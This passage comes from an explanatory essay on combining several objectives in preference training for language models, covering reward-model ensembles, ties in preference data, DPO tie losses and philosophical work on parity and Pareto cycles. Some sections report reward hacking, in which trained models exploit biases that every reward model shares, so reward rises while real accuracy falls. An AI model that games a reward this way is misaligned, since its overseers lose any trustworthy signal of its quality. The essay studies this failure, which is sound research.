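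Qian and colleagues added the length reward to the rewards for correctness and format, so a long response could outscore a slightly more correct one. A Pareto rule would prevent that, but it would still favour the longer of two equally correct responses. It is unclear how much harm this did in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because all the methods they compared used the length reward.

### When every reward model makes the same mistake

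An objective can pass the test and still be measured badly. Strong Pareto is about how good the options actually are, but a training rule can compare only their scores. If the reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness both overrate a certain style of answer, a response in that style can win on both signals and be worse on both objectives. The training comparison would then be wrong even though strong Pareto still held.

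The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from ensembles, in which several reward models score the same objective. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy five times for each of three tasks, using different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and news summaries that had to be factually consistent with the article.

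The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but they differed more when choosing among a language model's outputs. Given 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two of the largest reward models picked the same one as best 57% of the time if they came from the same pretrained copy, and 40% of the time if they came from different copies.

Those differences made ensembles useful. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled 64 summaries per post, kept the one with the highest reward, and used a larger reward model to compare it with a summary from the starting model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they started from the same pretrained model and 90.0% when they were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so its errors may overlap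 with those of the ensembles, but ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the judge.

Averaging reward models did not remove every fault. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining, and separately against each member. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, the share rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members. Under the ensemble, summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the amount of text they copied from the posts. Training for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

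These trends are indirect evidence, because they don't show how often all five reward models ranked a particular pair wrongly. But Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which the reward models all give a positive score to a long-winded reply that doesn't answer the user. Requiring unanimity would not catch such a mistake. If every model scores A above B, so do the ensemble's mean, median and minimum, and the weak Pareto rule also ranks A above B.

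Combining reward models trained for different objectives may help where adding more models of the same objective doesn't. Training for summary quality made summaries longer, while training for factual consistency made them shorter. If both reward models scored the same pair, these biases could conflict and leave the pair undecided. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this combination, and they observed the two biases on different kinds of text.

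Ensembles can also fail on questions with a definite answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on rewards derived from several evaluator models' judgements of its solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first, then fell with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but accuracy collapsed late in training in both cases.

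### How much agreement is worth

Suppose five reward models each rank 70% of pairs correctly, which is close to the 69.2% that Eisenstein and colleagues measured for their largest helpfulness models. If their errors are independent, all five are right on 0.7⁵ = 16.8% of pairs and all five are wrong on 0.3⁵ = 0.24%, so when they agree, they are right 98.6% of the time.

Now suppose that on half the pairs, the models' shared training leads them all to the same verdict, which is still right 70% of the time. On the other half, they err independently as before. They now agree on 59% of pairs instead of 17%, but a unanimous verdict is right only 74% of the time. A Pareto rule that treated each model as a separate signal would rank over three times as many pairs, but its rankings would be only slightly more reliable than a single model's verdicts. Shared errors can therefore make the rule seem more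 useful while making its rankings less reliable.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for averaged scores. With J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{where } J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

J_eff is the number of independent judges that would give an equally accurate average. At a correlation of 0.5, J_eff is 1.67 for five judges and 1.98 for a hundred, and adding more judges can't raise it above 2.

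Disagreement between judges is a poor warning of shared error, because judges with correlated errors agree more closely even though their average is less accurate. If the judges have no separate biases on a given prompt, the expected variance of their scores around the mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five judges with σ² = 1, raising the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0 to 0.9 cuts this variance from 0.80 to 0.08 but raises the error variance of their average from 0.20 to 0.92.

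Optimisation makes shared errors more damaging because it favours responses with high scores, including those that every judge overrates. When a developer samples K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, errors that vary between responses can inflate its expected score. Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on this inflation grows with √(log K), so going from 4 samples to 64 raises the limit by a factor of about 1.7. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from the judges' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty there, since all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

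Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge gives responses with lists two extra points. The scores would be the same whether those responses really are two points better or every judge overrates them, so developers need an outside measure of quality to tell which is true.

That measure can also mislead, because comparing the judges with it makes them all appear to share any random errors it has. Afrin and Shihab address this with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check of the answer and a judge from outside the ensemble. Exact checks are available for arithmetic and many tool calls, and the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* was visible because GSM8K comes with correct answers. Helpfulness has no answer key, so developers have to rely on fresh human judgements,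 which also contain errors.

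## What counts as a tie on an objective

An exact check can show that two answers are equally correct. On an objective like helpfulness, two responses can look equal for several reasons. The reason matters under the strong Pareto rule, because a win on one objective decides a pair only if the winning response is at least equal on the others.

A dataset may record a tie in four situations. The two scores may be exactly equal. They may differ by less than a tolerance the developer chose. The labeller may have skipped the comparison or been unsure. Or the labeller may have fully understood both responses and judged that neither was better but that they weren't equally good either. Ruth Chang calls this relation parity.

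The stored label seldom shows which of these happened, and sometimes it doesn't show that there was a tie at all. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback that developers often use for DPO. The prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally, and both responses correctly describe her work in ballet. GPT-4 gave each of them 8.5, yet the dataset stores one as preferred and the other as rejected. The 8.5 is also a weighted score across several objectives, including helpfulness and honesty, so two responses with the same total could still be a conflicting pair. Applying a Pareto rule therefore requires identifying ties on each objective separately.

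In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. Users declared a draw in 30–40% of the comparisons. GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 of the users' queries for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the least subjective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. In many draws, therefore, both models probably got an easy question right. A developer who discards draws will lose a larger share of easy, factual prompts than of other kinds.

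### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use a simple test to tell equality from parity. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) describes Chang's version, in which someone chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet based only on taste.

1. The eater tries both and finds neither tastier.
2. The eater tries the pie with whipped cream and finds it tastier than plain pie.
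3. The eater compares the pie with cream to the sorbet and still finds neither tastier.
4. If plain pie and sorbet were equally tasty, anything tastier than the pie would also be tastier than the sorbet.
5. So plain pie and sorbet are not equally tasty, even though neither is tastier than the other.

A developer could run the same test on a single objective. Suppose a labeller rates two explanations of compound interest as equally clear, one using a worked example and the other a graph. The developer fixes a clumsy sentence in the first and asks again. If the labeller agrees that the edit made the first explanation clearer but still can't rank it against the second, the two were not exactly equal in clarity before the edit.

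The result is less conclusive if the edited explanation wins. The two explanations may have been equal before the edit, or they may have been on a par and the edit was large enough to decide between them. Smaller edits would help distinguish these cases, until the labeller can no longer notice them.

A failed test doesn't establish parity either, because margin ties fail it too. With a tolerance of 0.5, suppose A scores 0.4, B scores 0.8 and an improved A scores 1.0. The improved version beats the original by 0.6 but still ties with B. An unsure labeller could also give the same answers, and the main objection to parity is based on this. On that view, which Wang attributes to a minority of philosophers, either one option is always better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Chang replies that the eater has tasted both desserts and is the authority on how they taste, so there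 is no missing fact to discover. This is convincing for desserts but much less so for harmlessness, where labellers may not know what a response would lead someone to do.

John Broome defends another explanation, that the comparison is vague. "Tastier overall" may have a blurred boundary, as "tall" does. Within the blurred zone it is neither true nor false that the pie is tastier, and a spoonful of cream isn't enough to move the comparison out of it. The test can't refute this, because vagueness would produce the same answers as parity. Chang separates the two by holding that in a case of parity it is never acceptable in itself to pick arbitrarily. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, disagrees, and thinks a coin toss is a perfectly good way to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

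The explanations matter to a developer mainly because they call for different remedies. More information can settle a comparison that is hard only because of ignorance, but if the comparison is vague or the responses are on a par, someone has to set a boundary or choose between the responses. None of the three explanations justifies recording the responses as equal.

### Why margin ties are not transitive

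Take three responses that score 0, 0.4 and 0.8 on one objective, and treat scores that differ by no more than 0.5 as tied.

| Pair | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.4 | tie |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 | tie |
| 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 | the response with 0.8 is better |

If ties were transitive, the first two rows would imply that the outer responses tie as well. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because for any tolerance ε above zero, the scores 0, 0.8ε and 1.6ε give the same pattern, provided the scale is fine enough to contain them. Parity isn't transitive either. As Goodman points out, the pie with cream can be on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, while the pie with cream is better than the plain pie.

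Ties within a margin ε are not transitive, although "better by more than ε" still is, because two such gaps in a row add up to more than 2ε. The strong Pareto rule counts ties as "at least as good", so margin ties can create cycles in its ranking.

### What each treatment does to the model

Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. In DPO, d starts at zero for every pair.

The simplest way to handle tied pairs is to drop them from the loss. The developers of Llama 3 asked annotators for four grades of preference, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers merged the top two grades and discarded the rest. Dropping a pair makes sense when the judgement is missing, since there is nothing to learn from it. But if two responses tie on helpfulness and differ on harmlessness,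 dropping the pair also discards the harmlessness comparison, which the strong rule would use.

Another treatment keeps the pair and labels it one half. Liu and colleagues write the loss for a label Z between 0 and 1 as

$$\mathcal{L} = -Z\log\sigma(d) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-d)$$

With Z = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With Z = ½, the loss is lowest at d = 0, so training pulls the two scores together. The Z = ½ loss is identical to the loss from two opposite labels, each with weight one half. A label of ½ therefore has the same effect on the model whether everyone thought the responses were equal or people split evenly over which was better.

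Liu and colleagues justify half labels by assuming that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population who prefer the first response. If 80% would prefer A, for example, 60% of annotators might mark A as better and 40% mark the two as the same, which averages to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, a half label carries specific information about what people would choose. It is a poor substitute for a missing label, because a labeller who skipped the comparison gave no evidence that others would split evenly.

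Evaluations also commonly give half marks for ties. *Ideation Arena* (2026) tests how well language models predict experts' choices between more than 6,000 pairs of research ideas. It gives each idea 0.5 when the experts declared a tie. Random guessing then scores between 50.57% and 51.85%, depending on how often experts declared ties on the dimension being judged.

### Likelihoods with a tie outcome

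Statisticians worked out in the 1960s and 1970s how to add a tie to the Bradley–Terry model as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold α. With ν = e^α, their model gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(A \sim B) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

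This amounts to a margin tie applied to noisy perceptions of the scores. Davidson started from a different requirement, that the odds of A winning against B winning should stay at e^d, as they are in the Bradley–Terry model. He made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances, which leads to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu_D e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(A \sim B) = 2\nu_D e^{-d/2}\,P(A \succ B)$$

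Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put both models into DPO. They set ν = 3 and ν_D = 1, so that responses with equal scores tie half the time. The table gives the resulting probabilities, calculated from the formulas.

| Gap d | Bradley–Terry: A wins / B wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
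|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50% | 25 / 50 / 25% | 25 / 50 / 25% |
| 1 | 73 / 27% | 48 / 42 / 11% | 39 / 47 / 14% |
| 3 | 95 / 5% | 87 / 11 / 2% | 67 / 30 / 3% |

Whether dropping ties is harmless depends on which model describes how people label comparisons. If they label as Rao and Kupper suppose, A wins 81% of the untied comparisons at a gap of 1, and training a Bradley–Terry model only on those would give a gap of 1.47. If they label as Davidson supposes, it would give the correct gap. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and proposes a correction.

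Training minimises −log P(A ≻ B) for a clear preference and −log P(A ~ B) for a tie. The next table shows how strongly each treatment widens (positive numbers) or narrows (negative numbers) the gap between two tied responses. The first row covers datasets that, like the one with the Ninette de Valois pair, store one of two tied responses as the winner.

| Treatment of the tied pair | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
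|---|---|---|---|
| Store A as the winner | +0.50 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label it one half | 0 | −0.23 | −0.45 |
| Rao–Kupper tie | 0 | −0.37 | −0.85 |
| Davidson tie | 0 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

At the start of DPO, a tied pair changes the model only if one response is falsely labeled the winner. A label of one half or a tie likelihood has no effect until updates on other pairs open a gap between the two tied responses. Training with either one then reduces that gap.

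### Dominance with a tolerance

The treatments so far tell a model what to learn from a tied pair. A tolerance can instead enter the Pareto rule itself, where it decides which pairs become training comparisons. With a tolerance ε_i for each objective, A ranks above B when

$$r_i(A) \ge r_i(B) - \varepsilon_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad r_i(A) > r_i(B) + \varepsilon_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

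A tolerance of 0.5 would settle cases like Vu and colleagues' two near-identical refusals. The strong rule leaves them undecided because of a 0.25-point gap in helpfulness, but with the tolerance that gap counts as a tie and the safer refusal ranks first. A tolerance also keeps the rule from ranking pairs that differ only slightly, such as two equally correct responses with 304 and 305 words of reasoning.

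Small losses can add up, though. With ten objectives and the same tolerance, a response that is 0.6 better on one and 0.4 worse on the other nine still ranks first.

Developers have to choose the tolerance, and they can use the Bradley–Terry model to interpret it. At a gap of 0.5, about 62% of labels should favour the higher-scoring response, so a tolerance of 0.5 ignores any smaller majority. Developers can also fit the tolerance to ties that people have declared. Tang and colleagues did this for predictions about which model would win a comparison. They predicted a draw whenever the two models' expected chances of winning differed by less than a set margin. They tried margins from 0.05 to 0.45 on the first 5% of each dataset and used the best one on the rest. With wider margins, they predicted more of the draws correctly but got more of the wins and losses wrong.

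### Experiments with tied pairs

In the main training experiments, from 2024, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate Chinese and French into English, and a smaller one to summarise Reddit posts. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair, storing the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner.

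Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made performance worse on all three tasks but kept the models closer to where they started. The tie-aware versions, trained on the same data, performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone and drifted less from the starting model.

Leaving ties out of training also seems to make a model overconfident about them. On new translation pairs, a model trained only on clear pairs often scored one of two tied translations far above the other. The gap between the two scores averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 0.0 and 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. When Chen and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify pairs as clear or tied, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of the clear pairs but only 33.1% of the tied ones. The Rao–Kupper version did much better on tied pairs (71.7%) but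 somewhat worse on clear ones (74.5%).

Guo and colleagues derived the same Rao–Kupper loss and used it to train Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. They report that it predicted preferences better than DPO and did better on MT Bench, a test of conversation. It also beat DPO on data without ties, so part of the gain must come from the loss pushing the two responses in each clear pair further apart.

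Half labels also have some support. Liu and colleagues held the number of training pairs fixed and found that reward models improved when a certain proportion of the pairs were ties.

Tang and colleagues provide more recent evidence, though it concerns rating models, not training them. Rating systems usually treat a draw as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the two models' ratings together. Ignoring draws improved predictions of later results by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, in relative terms, across four rating systems. This isn't a strong reason to drop ties from preference training, because a draw on an easy question shows little about which model is better in general but is direct evidence about the two responses the user compared.

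None of this shows how to handle uncertainty or parity. Chen and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when its automatic scores were close, and Guo and colleagues did so when GPT-4 gave equal totals. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* leaves human-labelled data with ties to future work.

### Equal options and hard choices

Even with many human ties, parity would remain a problem. If training on half labels succeeds, A and B end up with the same score. Any improvement that raises A's score then puts it above B, which the small-improvement test rules out for options on a par. Goodman makes this point about machine learning in general. A reward function reduces each option to one number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

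Wang extends the argument to systems with several objectives. He calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, a category that includes Chang's cases of parity. Chang uses the word differently, for things that lack a common unit of measurement. Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a Pareto front (the set of Pareto-optimal options) can distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones, and he calls this the Identification Problem.

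One of Wang's examples is a choice between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. If apples have a weight of 3 and oranges a weight of 2, both bundles total 17, so the weighted sum treats them as equal. Adding a fifth of an apple to the first bundle raises its total to 17.6 and makes it win, even if the person choosing would still have no preference.

A Pareto rule has the opposite fault of leaving the bundles undecided before and after the improvement, whether the person finds them equal or incommensurable. It also can't separate hard choices from easy ones. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, neither option dominates, because each is better than the other on at least one objective.

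Neither a prediction of 50% nor a record of what people chose can identify a hard choice. Equality and uncertainty can both produce a 50% prediction. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have already preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over, and the record would look the same. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" button would help, because few labellers could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. The small-improvement test uses only ordinary comparisons, which labellers can make. But it needs three comparisons for each pair, and each would need repeating because labellers agree on helpfulness only about 69% of the time.

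Wang suggests using several weighted sums with slightly different weights. If one option scores highest on all of them, the system prefers it. If the highest-scoring option differs between sums, the choice is hard. The table applies two such sums to the fruit bundles.

| Bundle | Weights 3.5 and 2 | Weights 2.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 apple, 7 oranges | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 apples, 4 oranges | 18.5 | 15.5 |
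| 3.2 apples, 4 oranges | 19.2 | 16.0 |
| 4 apples, 4 oranges | 22.0 | 18.0 |

The sums give different rankings of 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, even after an extra fifth of an apple is added. With a whole extra apple, they all give the same ranking. The method therefore passes the small-improvement test, and it ranks the Holocaust example correctly if every set of weights is reasonable.

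This is the weak Pareto rule applied to weighted sums instead of objectives. If the developer allowed every positive weight, the method would become the strong rule on the original objectives and leave as many pairs undecided. A narrower range ranks more pairs, but the developer then has to defend that range, which is easier than defending one exact set of weights but still involves some of the same difficulty. The method is also bad at recognising equality. With two objectives and two different ratios of weights, both sums tie only when the options have identical scores on each objective. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual proposal and did not test it.

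### Returning hard choices to people

Chang thinks that when a system detects a hard choice, it should "halt its processing and await human input", as she writes in a chapter that Wang quotes. This follows from her account of how people choose between options that are on a par. The existing reasons don't settle the choice, so further calculation won't find the right answer, but a person can create a new reason for one option by committing to it.

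Goodman applies this to a hiring algorithm. Its designers might require equal rates of correct and incorrect recommendations for men and women, or an equal chance of being recommended. These definitions of fairness usually can't all be met at once, and Goodman thinks some of them are on a par. People therefore have to commit to one before the system can apply it.

Wang objects that asking a person is often impractical. A self-driving car chooses a path at every moment, and handing each hard choice to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. He raises the same worry about trading, healthcare and military systems. Wang considers two alternatives. The system could choose at random, which may be inappropriate when the stakes are high, or it could revise its own objectives until it has a preference, which could lead it to pursue goals its developers never wanted.

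The objection has less force in preference training, where a pair can wait days for a human decision. The obstacle there is the amount of human work. PKU-SafeRLHF has 166,800 comparisons, and if only a tenth of them were hard, developers would need 16,680 further human decisions. They would also have to find the hard pairs first. If they sent people every pair that a Pareto rule leaves undecided, they would include easy ones, such as the request for the senator's home address, where hardly anyone would hesitate over which response to prefer.

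If Chang is right, two labellers who face options on a par can reasonably commit to different ones. Storing either answer as an ordinary preference would train the model as though one response had been better all along.

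## How reading "at least as good" as "not worse" produces cycles

Labellers find it hard to tell equality from parity, so a developer may ignore the difference and ask only that a response is not worse on any objective. Hedden and Muñoz call the resulting rule Super-Strong Pareto. It ranks A above B overall when A is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. If any two options are either ranked or exactly equal on every dimension, "not worse" means the same as "at least as good" and the rule is equivalent to Strong Pareto, but the two rules differ when options can be on a par.

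Hedden and Muñoz compare a family trip to the beach with brunch with friends. The beach is cheaper. On every other dimension, neither option is better, but they aren't equal either. Strong Pareto doesn't rank them, because the beach isn't at least as good on every dimension. Super-Strong Pareto ranks the beach higher, even if it is only a penny cheaper. If the café then takes two pence off the bill, the rule ranks brunch higher instead.

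The difference in wording is easy to miss. Hedden (2024) reports in *Parity and Pareto* that many famous figures have stated the Strong Pareto principle with "not worse" instead of "at least as good". Even using "at least as good" doesn't guarantee the narrower meaning, since Chang sometimes uses the phrase in a broad sense that covers incommensurable options.

### The No Objection Argument

The usual argument for Strong Pareto, which Hedden and Muñoz call the No Objection Argument, also supports the stronger rule.

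1. A is better than B in some way, which counts in favour of A.
2. A is not worse than B in any other way, so there is no objection to choosing A instead of B.
3. With no objection to choosing A, nothing defeats the point in its favour.
4. An undefeated point in favour is always decisive.
5. So A is better overall.

The name comes from a version about people, in which people have no grounds to object to a change that doesn't make them worse off. Premise 2 requires only that A be "not worse", so if the argument works, it establishes Super-Strong Pareto.

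Hedden and Muñoz accept premise 1 and agree that parity on a dimension is no objection to choosing A. The mistake is in premise 3, because parity can still count against the claim that A is *better*, and may be a reason to think that neither option is better overall. Suppose two explanations of compound interest are on a par for clarity, but one is slightly friendlier. Nobody could reasonably complain if a developer used the friendlier one, but that doesn't make it the better response.

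Strong Pareto doesn't depend on this argument. Hedden and Muñoz base it on their definition of a dimension as something that makes an option better overall when all else is equal. Parity isn't equality, so the definition doesn't support the stronger rule.

### Hare's cycle

Caspar Hare showed that Super-Strong Pareto leads to cycles. In Hedden and Muñoz's version, three options affect three people. Let x be the welfare of a life as a philosophy professor and y the welfare of a life as a journalist. A plus sign marks a slightly better version of a life. Neither life is better than the other, nor are they equally good, and the small improvements don't change that.

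| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | y | x+ | x |
| Person 2 | x | y | x+ |
| Person 3 | x+ | x | y |

A is better than B for person 3, who gets x+ instead of x. The other two people would change profession, so A isn't worse for them. Super-Strong Pareto therefore ranks A above B. In the same way, it ranks B above C because of person 1, and C above A because of person 2. Strong Pareto ranks none of these pairs.

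### Missing scores

Gaps other than parity can also cause such a cycle. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto, 2024) discusses a 1987 example by Larry Temkin in which each outcome leaves one of three possible people unborn. Higher numbers mean a better life.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 | 1 | – |
| v | 1 | – | 2 |
| w | – | 2 | 1 |

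Only person 1 exists in both u and v, and she does better in u. Only person 3 exists in both v and w, and does better in v. Only person 2 exists in both w and u, and does better in w. A rule that treats a missing person as having no objection ranks u above v, v above w and w above u. It also ranks an outcome with one person above an outcome with many people who are almost as happy as that person.

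Preference data can have the same gaps. If the columns are objectives and each response lacks one score, a developer who reads a blank as "not worse" gets Temkin's cycle. Blanks in pairwise labels are more troublesome, because they can produce a cycle with only two objectives, even when every label is correct. Suppose someone labels three responses to one prompt, judging each pair on only one objective, as in HH-RLHF. C is the most helpful, then A, then B, while B is more harmless than C. If A–B and C–A are labelled for helpfulness and B–C for harmlessness, the data contain A over B, B over C and C over A.

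Requiring stronger support doesn't rule out cycles. Sakamoto proves that they can occur even if A must be better for everyone except one person, for whom the two options can't be compared. The table follows the pattern of his proof, with three objectives and six responses.

| Response | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
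| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Each response beats the next on two objectives and is not compared with it on the third. Response 6 beats response 1 in the same way, which completes the cycle.

To prevent this, a rule must either let a missing comparison block a ranking or fill in the missing value. Sakamoto finds that both options have problems in population ethics. Letting non-existence block a ranking leaves many outcomes unranked, and giving it a fixed value can rank a vast population with poor lives above a smaller, happy one. Filling in the missing value is less of a problem in preference training, because an unlabelled response still has some degree of harmlessness, which a reward model can estimate.

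### Arguments that use the rule

Hedden argues that several influential arguments about population ethics, collective action, and decisions involving both parity and uncertainty are unsound because they depend on Super-Strong Pareto. In collective action problems, such as climate change, many people's small contributions add up. Hedden holds in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that some of these problems involve parity, so the choice of Pareto principle matters in those cases.

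Hedden thinks John Broome's main argument against parity begs the question in the same way, by assuming something that a believer in parity would deny. Broome relies on the collapsing principle, which says roughly that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Under this principle, as in the No Objection Argument, a consideration on one side is decisive when there is nothing on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle.

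According to Hedden, Super-Strong Pareto in effect rules out two options remaining on a par after one of them is slightly improved. It treats parity like equality, which any improvement can break.

### Denying parity or accepting cycles

A defender of the rule can avoid Hare's cycle by denying that parity exists. If the three people agree on how to rank x, x+ and y, each option in Hare's table is a rearrangement of the same three values, so none can dominate another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several defenses of this denial, including the claims that apparent parity is really vagueness or ignorance. Others argue from the logic of comparative words that, of any two things, one must be at least as tall, or as good, as the other.

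In *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Hedden is inclined to think that apparent incommensurability is vagueness. He points out that such apparent incommensurability also arises outside values. For example, one ecosystem may have two more species than another but slightly less genetic variety, and adding one more species to either wouldn't settle which is more biodiverse. If such cases are only vague, Strong and Super-Strong Pareto never disagree, so his objection to Super-Strong Pareto requires some genuine cases of parity.

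*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) gives a different argument against incomparable options. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and a coin toss determines what happens to two people. In the first lottery, one becomes an artist and the other a banker, and the coin decides which. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists on heads and both become bankers on tails. Both people's prospects are better in the second lottery, because it replaces a 50% chance of the artist's life with a 50% chance of an improved one. But no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first, because in every comparison someone switches between incomparable careers.

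Two plausible principles now conflict. Under the first, a lottery that is better for everyone in prospect is better overall. Under the second, one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than some outcome of the other. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that this conflict counts against incomparability, but acknowledge that someone committed to incomparability could reject the second principle. That seems the better choice if the case for parity is otherwise strong.

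The other way to defend Super-Strong Pareto is to accept that betterness can be cyclic, as Temkin and Stuart Rachels do. Most philosophers find this unacceptable. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. In Hare's case, each of the three options is also worse than another, so a rule meant to pick the best option can't pick any of them.

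Neither reply helps much with reward scores. A developer can deny parity and still introduce cycles by treating small gaps as ties.

### A cycle in reward scores

Take three responses to one prompt, with a tolerance of 0.5 on each of three objectives.

| Response | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

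A scores 0.8 more than B on the first objective and 0.4 less on each of the other two. The tolerance rule ignores the two losses and ranks A above B. B has the same gain and losses against C, with the gain on the second objective, and C has them against A, with the gain on the third. The rule therefore also ranks B above C and C above A, which completes a cycle.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong rule with exact ties | ranks no pair |
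| Strong rule with a tolerance of 0.5 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Majority of objectives | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Equal weights | three-way tie |

The cycle comes entirely from how the tolerance rule combines scores across objectives. Reward models give each response a fixed score on every objective, so ranking responses by any single objective cannot produce a cycle.

### Majority voting among objectives

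Majority voting can produce cycles when it is used to rank the pairs that a Pareto rule leaves undecided. It ranks A above B if A is better on most objectives, and it is appealing because it needs neither weights nor a tolerance. Cycles can arise even when every voter's preferences are consistent, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. Muñoz applies the paradox to three imaginary philosophers in *Sources of Transitivity*.

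| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Under majority rule, Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness, which makes a cycle. Adding the scores instead ranks Dina first, Ellie second and Fumi third. Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule for values, because it ignores the size of each win, so multiplying the depth scores by a million wouldn't change any result. He uses the rule to answer Temkin, who thinks that "better than" can fail to be transitive only if an option's value changes with what it is compared to. Dina's scores are the same in both of her comparisons, and the cycle still occurs.

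Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent cycles. For example, four responses could score (4, 3, 2, 1), (3, 2, 1, 4), (2, 1, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 2) on four objectives. Each response beats the next on three objectives, and the last beats the first on three as well. Sakamoto notes that the same pattern works for any larger number of objectives, so a rule can produce cycles even if it requires a response to score higher on all but one objective.

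A majority vote among weighted sums of the objectives can also produce cycles. Wang's proposal for hard choices ranks an option first only if it has the highest score under every set of weights. Suppose a developer relaxes this to "most sets of weights" and uses three sets, each giving a different objective a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1. For the responses A, B and C above, the three sums give the rankings A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Two of the three sums place A above C, two place C above B, and two place B above A.

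Hedden discusses a similar relation that Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz call "almost better than", which holds when most permissible preference orderings favour one option over another. Hájek and Rabinowicz use its lack of transitivity to explain why each change in a series can look like an improvement even though the final result is worse than the starting point.

### Why margin ties need three objectives

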